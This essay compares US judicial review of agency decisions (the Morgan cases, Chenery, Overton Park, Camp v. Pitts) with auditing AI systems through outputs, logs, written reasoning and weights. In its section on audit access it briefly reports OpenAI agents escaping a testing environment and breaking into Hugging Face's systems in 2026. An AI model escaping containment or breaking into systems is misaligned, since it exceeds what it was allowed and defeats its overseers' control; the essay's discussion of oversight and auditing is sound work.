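# Judging decisions by the record or by the decision-maker's mind: the Morgan and Overton Park rule and the auditing of AI

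## What a reviewer can look at: outcomes, records, stated reasons and inner workings

Judicial review is the power of courts to examine what a government body has done and to set it aside if the law did not allow it. In the United States, the main statute for it is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Judges in these cases mostly read the file that the government had in front of it and the reasons it gave at the time, and they seldom ask officials what they were really thinking. People who audit AI systems face a similar choice between judging a system by its inputs and outputs and studying the computation in between.

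### A refused permit

An invented case can illustrate both. An outfitter applies to a federal land agency for a permit to run guided canoe trips on a river. Ten weeks later the permit officer writes back to refuse, saying that the river already carries as many trips as its banks can withstand. The outfitter doubts this because the officer's brother-in-law runs canoe trips on the same river and the agency has never refused him a permit.

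An agency is a government body that makes decisions under powers granted by statute. The definitions section of the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* counts a permit as a license and the denial of a license as "agency action", so the outfitter has an action to challenge in court. The action must also be final, as the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) explains. A letter from the agency asking for better maps would ordinarily not be final action.

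The court could look first at the outcome. A judge can work out from a bare refusal whether the statute lets this agency refuse such permits at all, but can learn little about why it refused this one.

The administrative record is the material the agency had before it when it decided, such as the application, a survey of the riverbanks, monthly boat counts and perhaps a letter from an angling club. Under section 706 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, a court reviews "the whole record or those parts of it cited by a party". The agency puts that record together. Courts accept this because of the presumption of regularity, under which they assume that officials did their duty properly until evidence shows otherwise. *When Government Gets It Right* (Kranz, 2025) describes it as the assumption that the government follows the rules and tells the truth. If the land agency certifies a file of 212 pages,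 the court starts by assuming that those pages are the whole record.

This presumption can be hard to overcome. In *Blue Mountains Biodiversity Project v. Jeffries* (2024), an environmental group challenged a logging project at an Oregon lake before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The group wanted the record to include more than two thousand pages from the Forest Service's file on an earlier version of the project. The court refused because the Service had written that it restarted its analysis in 2019, and the group's evidence did not overcome the presumption. In other cases, many federal judges have concluded that the Trump administration's conduct forfeited the presumption, according to Just Security's *U.S. Supreme Court's Rejection of the "Presumption of Regularity"*.

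A reviewer can also look at the stated reasons. An agency that turns down a written application normally owes the applicant, under section 555(e) of the same title of the U.S. Code, "a brief statement of the grounds for denial". The grounds matter because courts usually apply arbitrary-and-capricious review, in which they ask whether the agency considered the relevant factors and explained its choice rationally. The judge asks whether the agency looked into how many canoes the river can take and whether the refusal follows from what it found, but does not decide the number. The court may well set the refusal aside if the survey put the river at half its capacity, but will probably uphold it if two surveys disagree and the agency had a sensible reason to prefer one. Courts give agencies considerable deference on such questions. SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County,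 Colorado* records an 8-0 ruling of May 2025 in which the Supreme Court reversed an appeals court for showing too little deference to an agency's environmental review of a railway.

There may be drafts and advice behind the letter. Suppose a junior ranger had sent the officer a memo recommending that the agency grant the request with a cap of three trips a week. The agency can usually withhold that memo under the deliberative process privilege, its qualified right to keep back advice and drafts that preceded a decision. The Ninth Circuit noted that the privilege does not cover facts on which the agency relied, so a boat count in the memo is not protected if the refusal rests on it. The same court held that deliberative documents are generally not part of the administrative record, absent bad faith or impropriety, so an agency need not list the ones it leaves out. Four of its judges objected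 that agencies could now sanitize what reviewing courts see.

The last thing a reviewer could look at is what the officer privately thought, such as that the banks were eroding or that family comes first. Courts usually decline to ask about this. The practice goes back to the Supreme Court's *Morgan* decisions, and in *Overton Park* (1971) the Court added an exception for strong showings of bad faith.

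These layers overlap in real disputes. In *Olivares v. Transportation Security Administration* (2016), a Venezuelan pilot had asked to train on large American-registered aircraft at a school in France. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which vets foreign pilots, refused by email, writing that it was "unable to determine that you do not pose a threat" and giving no grounds. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, held that the email did not provide the brief statement of grounds the law requires. Normally it would have sent the case back to the agency. But TSA had by then handed over its internal file, which contained a drug conviction, a suspicion of arms trafficking and a Massachusetts address that the pilot kept after his deportation. It had also filed a sworn declaration from the official who made the decision, dated more than four months after the refusal.

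The court accepted the declaration because it matched papers that already existed when she decided. Without that match, it might have been a post hoc rationalization, a reason supplied after the decision to defend it, and courts do not uphold decisions on that basis. TSA volunteered its internal communications, but a challenger who seeks them from an unwilling agency must overcome both the privilege and the presumption.

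### The same refusal by an AI system

Now suppose the agency gives the outfitter's application to a language model with access to the river files. The model writes the same refusal in the same words, and nobody at the agency edits the letter.

The letter is the output. The logs record what the system received, produced and did: the application, the standing instructions the agency wrote for all such cases, the survey pages a search tool retrieved, and the model's version and settings. An auditor might learn from the logs that the search never returned the newest boat count.

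Many models also produce written reasoning, called chain of thought, before the answer. Here it could fill a page, with a tally of current trips, a remark that the survey is four years old, and a few lines on whether a smaller permit would do, followed by the refusal. Researchers call the extent to which this text reflects what caused the answer its faithfulness.

The innermost things a reviewer can look at are the model's weights and activations. Weights are numbers fixed by training, and activations are numbers the model computes while processing a particular input, such as this application. Neither is in words, so an auditor needs tools to interpret them. One such tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect one property from the activations. Researchers disagree about how far to trust the results of these tools.

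Activations also exist only briefly, and operators rarely store them, according to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026). An investigator with the exact weights and input could in principle recompute them, but only if the log and that version of the model have survived. The provider may have replaced the model without telling anyone.

| Layer | When an official refuses | When an AI system refuses | Where the match is loose |
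|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The refusal | The output | The officer decided once. An auditor can run the system again and again. |
| Record | Application, survey, boat counts | Logs: inputs, retrieved documents, actions, settings | The agency compiles its record for the court and leaves drafts out. Logging software keeps whatever the operator set it to keep, drafts included. |
| Stated reasons | The grounds in the letter | The explanation in the output, and perhaps the written reasoning | No official has adopted the written reasoning as the agency's grounds. |
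| Drafts and advice | The ranger's memo | The written reasoning | The memo came from a colleague. The model generates its own reasoning text and then builds the answer on it. |
| Inner workings | The officer's private thinking | Weights and activations | The officer can answer questions, truthfully or not. Weights are the same for every applicant, so they resemble an officer's training more than a thought about this permit. |

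Written reasoning fits the table least well, so it appears in two rows. It resembles a draft because it comes before the answer and may contain ideas that the final text drops. It also resembles a statement of reasons because it is often the fullest written account of how the system reached the refusal.

Courts have had to classify documents of this in-between kind. The Department of Justice's *The Supreme Court's Exemption 5 Ruling* summarizes a 2021 case in which the Court held, 7-2, that draft opinions on endangered wildlife were privileged. The test is whether a document communicates a policy on which the agency has settled. The label "draft" is relevant but not decisive, and a document does not become final just because nothing came after it. This test is hard to apply neatly to the written reasoning in the canoe refusal. The closing lines may match the letter exactly, while earlier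 lines describe a smaller permit that the letter left out. And nobody at the agency settled on any of it unless an official read the page and agreed.

Auditors of AI systems have an advantage that the first row of the table doesn't show. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that querying an AI system repeatedly is straightforward. An auditor could submit the outfitter's application five hundred times under different surnames, or with the brother-in-law's company as the applicant, and count the refusals. The counts would be evidence about why the system refuses, even though they come from outcomes alone.

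### How far in an auditor can get

Which layers an outsider can examine depends on their access, which auditors describe in terms borrowed from security and software testing. Black-box access lets an auditor send queries and study the outputs. With grey-box access, the auditor also sees logs and deployment settings, such as the land agency's standing instructions. White-box access extends to the weights and activations. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "outside-the-box access" for a separate kind of access, which covers documents about how people built and tested the system, including code, training data and internal evaluation results.

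The term "grey-box" has different meanings. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it for access to logs, prompts and settings without any view inside the model, which corresponds to an administrative record. Casper and colleagues use it for a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities from which a model picks its next word, and they class deployment details as "outside-the-box" access. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) uses only the other three terms. Anyone who reads that an audit had grey-box access should check which meaning applies.

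Different parties tend to have access to different layers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe the typical grey-box investigator as an organization that deploys someone else's model. The model's owner has white-box access, and a regulator who arrives after the fact has black-box access. In the river case, the land agency holds the logs and the vendor holds the weights. The outfitter has only one letter, which is less than black-box access because the outfitter cannot query the system.

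*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats the first three levels of access as cumulative and outside-the-box access as separate. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) links the two kinds of access, so that an evaluator who sees more of the model also gets more information about it.

In practice, investigators can get less access. In 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices with seven questions agreed in advance. They lacked even black-box access to the main model involved, because they could not query it, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their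 report. Such third-party access often depends on the developer's discretion, as *Frontier AI Auditing* observes. An agency in court has less choice about what to disclose, because Congress directed courts by statute to review "the whole record".

The access an audit needs depends on what the auditor wants to know. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits by training small neural networks to act as the auditor. In one task, the network had to estimate how differently each of 1,650 purpose-built classifiers treated two groups of people. More queries and a larger auditing network helped more than deeper access to the classifiers' inner workings. In another task, the network had to catch a developer who passed off the model's response to a different input as the real one, and access to the model's inner workings was decisive. By analogy, an auditor could probably find out from queries alone whether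 the permit system refuses newcomers more often than established outfitters. The auditor might need more access to find out whether the vendor had shown them the system's real answers.

An output audit uses only inputs, outputs and logs, while an internal inspection reads weights or activations. Like the judge in the outfitter's case, an auditor has to decide when the record is enough and what should justify looking beyond it. The judge must decide whether a brother-in-law on the river is reason enough to put the officer under oath, and the auditor might have to decide whether a lopsided count of refusals is reason enough to ask the vendor for the weights.

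## How courts came to bar questions about officials' thinking, 1936 to 1973

The rule against questioning officials grew out of a dispute over fees for selling livestock. Ranchers who shipped animals to the Kansas City stockyards sold them through private commission firms, which the court opinions call "market agencies". Under the Packers and Stockyards Act of 1921, the Secretary of Agriculture could cap the firms' fees if he found them unreasonable, but only after a "full hearing". Secretary Henry A. Wallace set caps in June 1933, and the firms challenged them in fifty lawsuits, which the trial court heard together. The dispute reached the Supreme Court four times, in 1936, 1938, 1939 and 1941, and lawyers call the decisions *Morgan* I to IV.

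### The stockyard cases

Wallace inherited the case. An examiner took evidence from December 1930 to November 1932, finishing months before Wallace took office. One court put the transcript at about 10,000 pages and another put it at 13,000, and there were more than 1,000 pages of exhibits as well. An acting secretary heard the lawyers' closing arguments in March 1933, and Wallace signed the order less than three months later.

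The firms alleged that Wallace had signed the order without hearing or reading any of the evidence or looking at their briefs, so that he knew only what his staff had told him. The trial court struck out the allegation, so nobody had to answer it. In 1936 the Supreme Court reversed. Congress had made the order depend on a hearing, and the Court held that "the officer who makes the determinations must consider and appraise the evidence", words it repeated in *Morgan v. United States* (1938). An examiner could still take the testimony, and competent subordinates could sift and analyze it, so the usual summary of the rule, that the one who decides must hear, is not meant literally. But a judge now had to find out what Wallace had done with their work.

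Wallace answered written questions from the firms, and then he and several of his assistants testified. He said that he had read the briefs and a transcript of the closing arguments, gone through the 180 findings his staff had drafted, and looked at parts of the evidence. Two of the three trial judges thought this was enough. Judge Otis (1937), in *Morgan v. United States*, wrote that nobody could administer the Act if the Secretary personally had to read everything. He admitted that the judges had not read all the testimony either, although they had a duty to consider the case afresh, and he predicted that the Supreme Court justices would not read it all on appeal.

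The third judge, Van Valkenburgh, heard the same testimony and called Wallace's examination of the case "casual and perfunctory in the extreme". In his view, Wallace had accepted the staff's findings because he thought the staff were better placed to decide. The judges had the Secretary's own account of what he read and still disagreed about whether it amounted to considering the evidence.

In April 1938 the Supreme Court reversed again, because the firms never had a fair chance to learn what they were supposed to rebut. The decision had little to do with how carefully Wallace had read. The government had filed no brief, and its lawyer had kept his oral argument "very general" to save time. The 180 findings came from the Bureau of Animal Industry, the part of the department that had argued the government's side. Its officials discussed the findings with Wallace in private, and the firms first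 saw them when they received the final order. Chief Justice Hughes compared the order to a judgment that any higher court would throw out, one in which the judge let the plaintiff's lawyer write the findings, discussed them with that lawyer alone and adopted them without showing the defendant.

The Supreme Court said little about Wallace's own thinking. When asked whether the order was his independent conclusion, Wallace had said it was, then described it more exactly as his "own independent reactions to the findings" of the Bureau's staff. The Court assumed that he had understood the evidence well enough. It agreed with the government that courts should not try "to probe the mental processes of the Secretary" if he had given the hearing the law required.

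Five weeks later the Court made this less clear when it refused the government's request for a rehearing. The government had complained that the Court had contradicted its 1936 decision, but the Court insisted that it had applied the 1936 rule. It pointed to Wallace's "frank disclosure", from which it appeared that he had not made the necessary findings "upon his own consideration of the evidence". This is hard to reconcile with the April opinion, which said that courts should not probe the Secretary's mind, because the Court was now treating his testimony about how he had reached his decision as part of the reason for setting aside his order.

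The order was void, but the courts still had to decide who would get the money the firms had paid into court. The trial court had suspended Wallace's caps during the lawsuits on condition that the firms deposit whatever they charged above them, and by late 1937 the fund held more than half a million dollars. Wallace reopened the proceeding to decide what charges would have been reasonable from 1933 to 1937, but the trial court awarded the fund to the firms before he ruled. In 1939 the Supreme Court reversed for the third time and told the trial court to hold the money until the Secretary had ruled. He ruled a month later and set the charges at the level of his original order. This time he had given the firms the 1933 findings in advance, as the starting point of the inquiry.

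The firms had also asked Wallace to step aside for bias, because he had written to a newspaper criticizing the 1938 decision in the mistaken belief that it gave the fund to the firms. He explained the mistake and denied any bias. He added that he might have stepped aside to keep the peace if the firms had not also been arguing that only the Secretary could legally make the order. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court accepted his response and ruled that an official who held strong views on a dispute, and had published them, could still decide it.

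People now cite the *Morgan* cases for another ruling in the same decision. At the trial over the new order, the district court had let the firms' lawyers take Wallace's deposition, which meant questioning him under oath before trial, over the government's objection. Wallace then appeared at the trial, where the lawyers asked how he had reached his conclusions, how much of the record he had studied and what he had discussed with his staff. The Supreme Court held that both the deposition and the questions at trial were improper. It reasoned that courts and agencies work together to do justice and should respect each other's independence. The Court upheld the new order eleven years after the proceeding began.

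### Whether he considered it, and how well

The 1936 and 1941 decisions are hard to apply together. Under the 1936 decision, an order is invalid if the Secretary did not consider the evidence. The Secretary knows best whether he did, but under the 1941 decision the firms' lawyers should not have asked him. Anyone who suspects that an official signed an order without reading the evidence therefore has a good legal claim but usually no way to prove it.

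In 1938 the government's lawyers had argued that the 1936 decision let a court investigate a claim that the Secretary had heard neither evidence nor argument. Once it was clear that he had heard the argument, they said, the court could not test how thoroughly he had thought about it. This distinction is sensible, and it fits the condition in the 1938 opinion that the Secretary must first have given the hearing required by law. It would let a challenger prove, for example, that an official was away at sea when the briefs arrived and signed the order before he returned.

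In 1941 the Court condemned questions about how much Wallace had studied and whom he had consulted. He had answered similar questions in 1937, after the Court itself sent the case back to find out whether he had held a proper hearing. The 1941 decision did not overrule the 1936 one, so officials still had a duty to consider the evidence. But a challenger now had to prove a breach of that duty mostly from documents, such as records of when papers reached the official's desk.

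### Stated grounds and the whole record

*SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943) settled what serves as the reason for a decision when a judge may not ask the official what he was thinking. The managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred stock while it was reorganizing. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which had to approve the reorganization, refused to let them exchange that stock for shares in the new company on the same terms as everyone else. The Commission relied on older court decisions about the duties that managers owe to shareholders, and did not accuse these managers of fraud.

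The Supreme Court found that those decisions did not forbid the purchases. The Commission's lawyers then defended the order by citing the Commission's experience of how managers can abuse a reorganization. The Court refused to consider this reason, though it might have been a good one, because the Commission had not given it. A court upholds an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted, so the Court sent the case back to the Commission. The Commission reached the same result again, this time based on its experience and the statute, and in 1947 the Court upheld it. Bamzai's *The "Administrative Process" in the 1940s Court* lists both *Chenery* rulings among the decisions that shaped administrative law in that decade.

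Under the 1941 *Morgan* decision, a challenger may not go behind an agency's stated reasons to find worse ones. *Chenery* similarly bars the government from defending the agency's action with better ones. The two rules depend on each other, because it would be unfair to hold a challenger to the official explanation if the agency could replace it whenever it looked weak.

Congress had meanwhile been trying to write a general code for agencies. An attempt at the start of the decade failed, as Bamzai recounts, and the Administrative Procedure Act followed in 1946. Its section on judicial review requires courts to consider whether an error did any harm and to review the "whole record", which it does not define. This hardly mattered in a proceeding like the stockyard case, which had a hearing with a transcript and numbered exhibits. But agencies make most of their decisions without such a hearing.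 An official reads some papers, talks to colleagues and signs a letter. It was far from obvious what counted as the whole record of a decision like that, and the question reached the Supreme Court in 1971 in a case about a road.

### A highway through Overton Park

Overton Park covers 342 acres near the center of Memphis, Tennessee. In 1971 it had a zoo, a nine-hole golf course, an outdoor theater and 170 acres of forest. Federal highway officials had approved a route through the park for Interstate 40 in 1956. The six-lane highway, mostly below ground level, would have destroyed 26 acres of the park and cut the zoo off from the rest.

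Congress then passed statutes in 1966 and 1968 that barred the Secretary of Transportation from approving federal money for a road through a public park unless there was "no feasible and prudent alternative" and the project included "all possible planning to minimize harm" to the park. In April 1968 the Secretary announced that he agreed with local officials on the park route. A new Secretary, John Volpe, announced final approval in November 1969. Neither announcement gave any findings, and nobody had explained why the road could not go around the park or why the design could not spare more of it.

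A citizens' group sued. It argued that the road could pass north or south of the park, or through a tunnel beneath it. It also argued that the Secretary had never made up his own mind and had gone along with the Memphis City Council. To prove this, the group wanted to depose a former Federal Highway Administrator, who had described a meeting with the council to a Senate subcommittee. The government replied with affidavits, which are sworn written statements, saying that the Secretary had made the decision himself and had good grounds for it. Its lawyers had obtained them for the lawsuit. The group filed affidavits that contradicted them.

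The lower courts refused the deposition because they believed the law prohibited any questioning about an official's mental processes. They then ruled for the government on the affidavits, without a trial. This was rather odd, since the government could submit evidence about how the Secretary had decided but the citizens' group could not question anyone about it.

Justice Marshall's opinion in *Citizens To Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) reversed the lower courts. He first rejected the government's reading of the statute, under which "prudent" left the Secretary free to weigh the park against cost, safety and disruption to residents. He reasoned that the park would nearly always lose on those measures, because the public already owns it and nobody lives there, so a road through it is cheap and displaces no one. Congress would not have needed a statute if it had wanted the usual weighing.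 The Secretary could approve the route only if the alternatives presented "unique problems".

Marshall then set out how a court should review such a decision. The court first asks whether the Secretary stayed within his authority, which here meant whether he could reasonably have believed that there was no feasible alternative or that the alternatives involved unique problems. Then, under arbitrary-and-capricious review, it asks whether the Secretary considered the relevant factors and made no clear error of judgment. Finally, it asks whether he followed the required procedure. Marshall accepted that the Secretary was entitled to the presumption of regularity, but still required "a thorough, probing, in-depth review", though a court could not substitute its own judgment for the agency's.

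A court could not do any of this from the affidavits. Marshall called them post hoc rationalizations, citing *Chenery*, and they were not the "whole record" that the 1946 Act required. He defined that record as what "was before the Secretary at the time he made his decision", which applies whether or not there was a hearing. The Supreme Court did not have those papers, so it returned the case to the trial court to review them.

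The papers might not reveal why the Secretary had decided as he did, and here Marshall turned to testimony. The trial court could require the officials who took part to explain themselves on the stand. Such questioning was "usually to be avoided", he wrote, citing the 1941 *Morgan* decision. What came next depended on whether the agency had made findings when it decided:

- If it had, a challenger needed "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before anyone could question the officials.
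- If it had not, as in Memphis, no such showing was necessary. Questioning the decision-makers might be the only way to review the decision effectively.

Even without findings, the trial court did not have to call officials to testify. The Secretary could still write formal findings, and the court could use them if it read them critically, because they too would be partly a post hoc rationalization. Marshall left the choice to the trial court but asked it to use the quicker method.

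The bad-faith exception that later lawyers argue over is half of one sentence in this passage. It did not decide the case, because the Secretary had made no findings and nobody needed to show bad faith. Marshall did not say what would count as a strong showing. According to Marshall, the lower courts had simply misread a rule about what courts usually avoid as a flat prohibition.

Justice Black, joined by Justice Brennan, agreed that the lower courts were wrong but would have sent the whole matter back to the Secretary. He found "not one word" in the record to show that the Secretary had tried to obey Congress, apart from some late explanations that seemed to come from the government's lawyers. Justice Blackmun was more forgiving. He thought the record was thin because the project was over a decade old, several officials had handled it, and Congress had imposed the new standards on a route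 that was already largely settled.

Black eventually got roughly what he wanted. The trial court heard evidence for several weeks, and in January 1972 it sent the decision back to Volpe because it was not satisfied that any Secretary had made the determination the statute required. A year later Volpe declined to approve the route, and Interstate 40 was never built through the park.

### A new bank in Hartsville

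*Overton Park* could have made testimony by officials common. Agencies make many decisions with little or no written explanation, and a challenger could now argue that each was like the one in Memphis. Two years later, the Court rejected most of that argument in a short unsigned opinion.

In 1967 applicants asked the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal official who charters national banks, for permission to open one in Hartsville, South Carolina. He refused in a brief letter. When they asked him to reconsider, he sent an examiner for a second look, then refused again. His second letter said he had been "unable to reach a favorable conclusion as to the need factor". It listed five institutions already serving the area, from a savings and loan association with $5.4 million in deposits to a bank with $12.8 million.

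The trial court read the record and the two letters and upheld the refusal, saying that the Comptroller might have been wrong but had not been arbitrary. The appeals court thought he had twice failed to explain himself clearly, so it ordered a full trial. The applicants would present their evidence first, the Comptroller would respond with his, and the judge would make his own findings.

The Supreme Court rejected that plan in *Camp v. Pitts* (1973). It said a reviewing court should focus on "the administrative record already in existence, not some new record" made in the courtroom. A trial is a remedy for poor fact-finding, but the appeals court had objected to the agency's poor explanation. If that explanation was too thin to review, the trial court should get a fuller one from the agency, "either through affidavits or testimony", as *Overton Park* had contemplated.

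So the opinion still allowed testimony, but the Supreme Court added a caveat that reduced the need for it. Unlike the Memphis decision, the Hartsville decision had been explained at the time. The letter may have been "curt", but it gave the deciding reason, that the town did not need another bank. The refusal would therefore have to "stand or fall on the propriety of that finding". Citing *Chenery*, the Supreme Court said that if the record did not support the finding, the reviewing court had to cancel the decision and return it to the Comptroller for further consideration.

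Under this approach an official's testimony adds little. If the Comptroller had testified to an excellent second reason for refusing, such as doubts about the applicants' finances, *Chenery* would have barred the court from relying on it. If he had only repeated the first reason at greater length, the judge would still have had to check it against the same record. Sending the case back is simpler, because the agency can then adopt a new reason openly, as the Securities and Exchange Commission did, and a court can review that decision. The drawback for the applicants is that the agency may well refuse them again with a better explanation.

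Lower courts followed the Supreme Court and went a bit further. In *Bank of Commerce of Laredo v. City National Bank of Laredo*, decided soon afterwards, a bank wanted the trial court to obtain more explanation from the Comptroller and to allow it discovery, the process by which one side demands evidence from the other. The appeals court answered that most precedent "bars plaintiffs from deposing the Comptroller" or making him answer written questions, citing both the 1941 *Morgan* decision and *Camp v. Pitts*.

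The bar also came to cover the advice that officials receive. The Justice Department's *Use of Technical Advisers by Board of Contract Appeals* (1981) reviewed the decisions for a board that wanted to hire engineers to help it understand technical evidence. Courts had reasoned that disclosing an assistant's summaries or recommendations would itself probe the official's mind, so the other side could not normally see them. The 1938 concern for a fair hearing still limited this secrecy, because the advice had to rest entirely on evidence already in the record. A commission valuing property destroyed in Micronesia during the Second World War had relied on a price guide of about 40 pages that its staff had compiled. A court held that the guide was evidence and that claimants should have been able to see it and comment on it.

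The memo also described the exception for misconduct a little differently from Marshall. It referred to a "prima facie" showing, which ordinarily means enough evidence to call for an answer and sounds easier to make than a strong showing. But the Justice Department acknowledged that the difference might not help anyone much, because a litigant who cannot see the advice, or does not know that it exists, will not normally be able to show that something was wrong with it.

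### The procedure that resulted

By the end of 1973 a court reviewing an ordinary agency decision, made without a formal hearing, would proceed roughly as follows.

1. The agency files the administrative record, and the court starts from the presumption of regularity.
2. The court looks for the reasons that the agency gave when it decided. A short letter is enough if it shows what settled the matter.
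3. The court tests those reasons against the statute and the record. It asks whether the agency had the authority to act, considered the relevant factors, avoided any clear error of judgment and followed the required procedure.
4. If the reasons hold up, the court upholds the decision. If they fail, it sets the decision aside and sends the matter back to the agency, even if the government's lawyers have since thought of a better reason.
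5. If the agency gave no reasons, or gave reasons too unclear to test, the court asks the agency to explain. The explanation can come as an affidavit or as new findings, and the court reads it with some suspicion because the agency wrote it after the event. The court can also return the whole matter to the agency.
6. The court considers ordering officials to testify only if those steps leave it unable to review the decision, or if the challenger makes a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior. Where the agency made findings at the time, the challenger needs that showing before any questioning can start. Where it made none, the court may call the officials without it, but can still choose a written explanation instead.

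## The case for judging officials by the record alone

After 1973, a challenger who suspected that an official had hidden the real reason for a decision could seldom question that official about it in court. Judges have given several arguments for this restriction, but some of them would justify only a much narrower rule.

### The comparison with judges and jurors

In 1941 the Supreme Court justified the bar on probing officials' mental processes as a matter of respect between courts and agencies. It compared officials to judges, writing that questioning a judge in this way "would be destructive of judicial responsibility", a passage Judge Russell (1991) relied on in *Franklin Savings Association v. Ryan*. The argument has force. Congress gave the choice of stockyard fees to the Secretary of Agriculture, and a court that examines how hard he studied and whose advice he ignored has begun to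 supervise his work and may be tempted to make the choice itself. Judges would object if an agency summoned them to explain a ruling against it.

Judges had been protecting one another from such questions for decades, as in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Fayerweather v. Ritch* (1904). Most of Daniel Fayerweather's estate was to go to a group of colleges through a secret trust. His widow and heirs had signed releases of their claims, but the heirs later alleged fraud. A New York judge, sitting without a jury, ruled for the colleges and made no findings about the releases. The heirs sued again in federal court, where the judge testified, about six years after his ruling, that he had not considered whether the releases were valid.

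The Supreme Court called this testimony "obviously incompetent", meaning that no court should have admitted it. The colleges could not have won unless the releases were valid, so in law the judge had decided that they were, whatever he remembered. This is hard on the heirs, since the one person who knew said he had not. But they had also appealed. One higher court in New York had the full evidence before it and found nothing to support the claim of fraud, and the state's highest court refused to reopen the question.

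The comparison with judges suits some officials better than others. The 1941 opinion relied on the resemblance between Secretary Wallace's hearing and a court case, but the officer who turns down a canoe permit holds no hearing. A judge also has no stake in the dispute and does not choose the evidence, whereas the agency that defends the permit refusal also assembles the file.

Courts protect jurors too. In *Mattox v. United States* (1892), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a matter in "the personal consciousness of one juror" cannot be used to overthrow a verdict. But a juror may describe overt acts, such as someone reading a newspaper report of the case aloud in the jury room.

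The Court made a further exception in *Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado* (2017). After a jury convicted a man of harassment and unlawful sexual contact, two jurors told his lawyers that a third had thought him guilty because he was Mexican. The Court held that a trial judge must be able to consider such evidence when a juror has clearly stated that he relied on racial stereotypes or hostility to convict. As with the bad-faith exception for officials, the challenger needs strong evidence before any inquiry starts. That evidence is easier to get from a jury room, because the other jurors hear what was said and can talk about it after the trial. An official might reveal as much to a colleague, but the deliberative process privilege may cover the conversation, and the colleague may keep quiet for fear of losing her job.

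### Candid advice

A junior ranger who thinks the river has room for three more trips a week might not say so in a memo if the outfitter's lawyer could read it in court. Questioning the ranger's boss about the memo would discourage candid advice just as much as producing it would. Courts have therefore treated the privilege for advice and the bar on questioning officials as parts of the same protection.

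*Franklin Savings* involved both. Danny Wall, the director of the federal Office of Thrift Supervision, had placed a Kansas savings association under a conservator, which takes over the management. The association sued. A magistrate found that the agency's record might be incomplete, and the association's lawyers then obtained thousands of documents and questioned many of the agency's staff. Wall testified as well, but he refused to answer five questions:

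1. Why did he decide to impose the conservatorship?
2. What information did he rely on?
3. What were the sources of that information?
4. Did he talk to anyone at the agency about it?
5. Did anyone at the agency give him information that led him to do it?

The trial court held him in contempt. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighboring states, threw out the contempt order. Russell explained that the questions concerned Wall's mental processes and his subordinates' advice, and that nobody had accused him of misconduct.

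The need for candor is a good reason to bar the last two questions but a poor reason to bar the first, because a motive that Wall kept to himself cannot have come from a subordinate who needed protection. The same problem arose in the litigation over Love Canal, a landfill in Niagara Falls where a chemical company had dumped more than 21,000 tons of waste. When the state and federal governments sued for their cleanup costs, the company wanted to ask New York's health officials whether anything besides health had influenced their declaration of an emergency. Curtin (1988), the judge in *United States v. Hooker Chemicals & Plastics Corp*, recounts how a special master, who handled such disputes for the court, sorted the questions. The master did not accept that the need for candor justified complete protection for thoughts an official had never shared. He shielded the officials' thinking up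 to the moment of decision, mainly to support the privilege for advice, but he let the company ask about their final views. He blocked the questions in 11 of 40 instances. No one in that lawsuit asked the court to review an agency's decision, so the ruling did not loosen the bar for cases like Wall's.

### Thirteen days in office

Senior officials sign far more than they can read. Judge Friendly (1974) gave this great weight in *National Nutritional Foods Association v. Food and Drug Administration*, when opponents of new vitamin rules wanted to question the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency had been working on rules for the contents and labels of vitamin and mineral supplements since 1962. Its hearings lasted almost two years and produced more than 32,000 pages of testimony. When it published near-final rules in January 1973, it received 1,000 pages of formal objections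 and 20,000 letters. The commissioner, Charles Edwards, then resigned. His successor, Alexander Schmidt, took office on July 12 and signed the rules on July 25. In those 13 days he signed 14 final regulations, 13 proposed ones and six notices.

The opponents said they did not want to probe Schmidt's mental processes, only to find out whether he had exercised them at all. He would have needed to read about 1,500 letters a day, not counting the transcript. Friendly admitted that his court would have had to grant the request between the first *Morgan* decision, in 1936, and the last, in 1941. But he thought the last decision had undone most or all of the first. It was enough if Schmidt had considered the summaries of the objections and the FDA's answers, and had discussed them with his staff. The court would presume he had done so, "absent the most powerful preliminary showing to the contrary".

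Friendly was right that government "would become impossible" if every new commissioner had to master a decade of work before signing anything, because an agency would stall whenever its head resigned. But the opponents were asking for Schmidt's testimony, which might have taken an afternoon. The best argument for refusing is that more requests would have followed, since opponents had filed fifteen petitions against these two orders alone, and Schmidt had signed a dozen other final regulations in the same fortnight. That is a good reason to ration testimony, or to start with written questions to an aide, but a weaker reason to refuse every question when the dates raise a doubt.

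Friendly also thought the presumption of regularity mattered more for general rules than for rulings in individual cases. The comparison with judges would suggest the reverse, since judges rule on individual cases. By 1974 the bar on questioning officials about their reasoning depended less on that comparison and more on the volume of government business.

### Many minds and poor witnesses

When several people decide together, there may be no single motive to find. In *Chicago, Burlington & Quincy Ry. Co. v. Babcock*, Holmes (1907) considered a Nebraska board that valued railroads for tax. The railroads alleged that the board, frightened by political clamor, had decided in advance to add about nineteen million dollars to their assessment and had then pretended to calculate it. Their lawyers cross-examined the board's members, including the governor, about how their minds had worked. Holmes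 called this "wholly improper", and it had revealed little. The final figures, which some members thought too low and one thought too high, looked like a compromise, and what had influenced each member was "little more than a guess".

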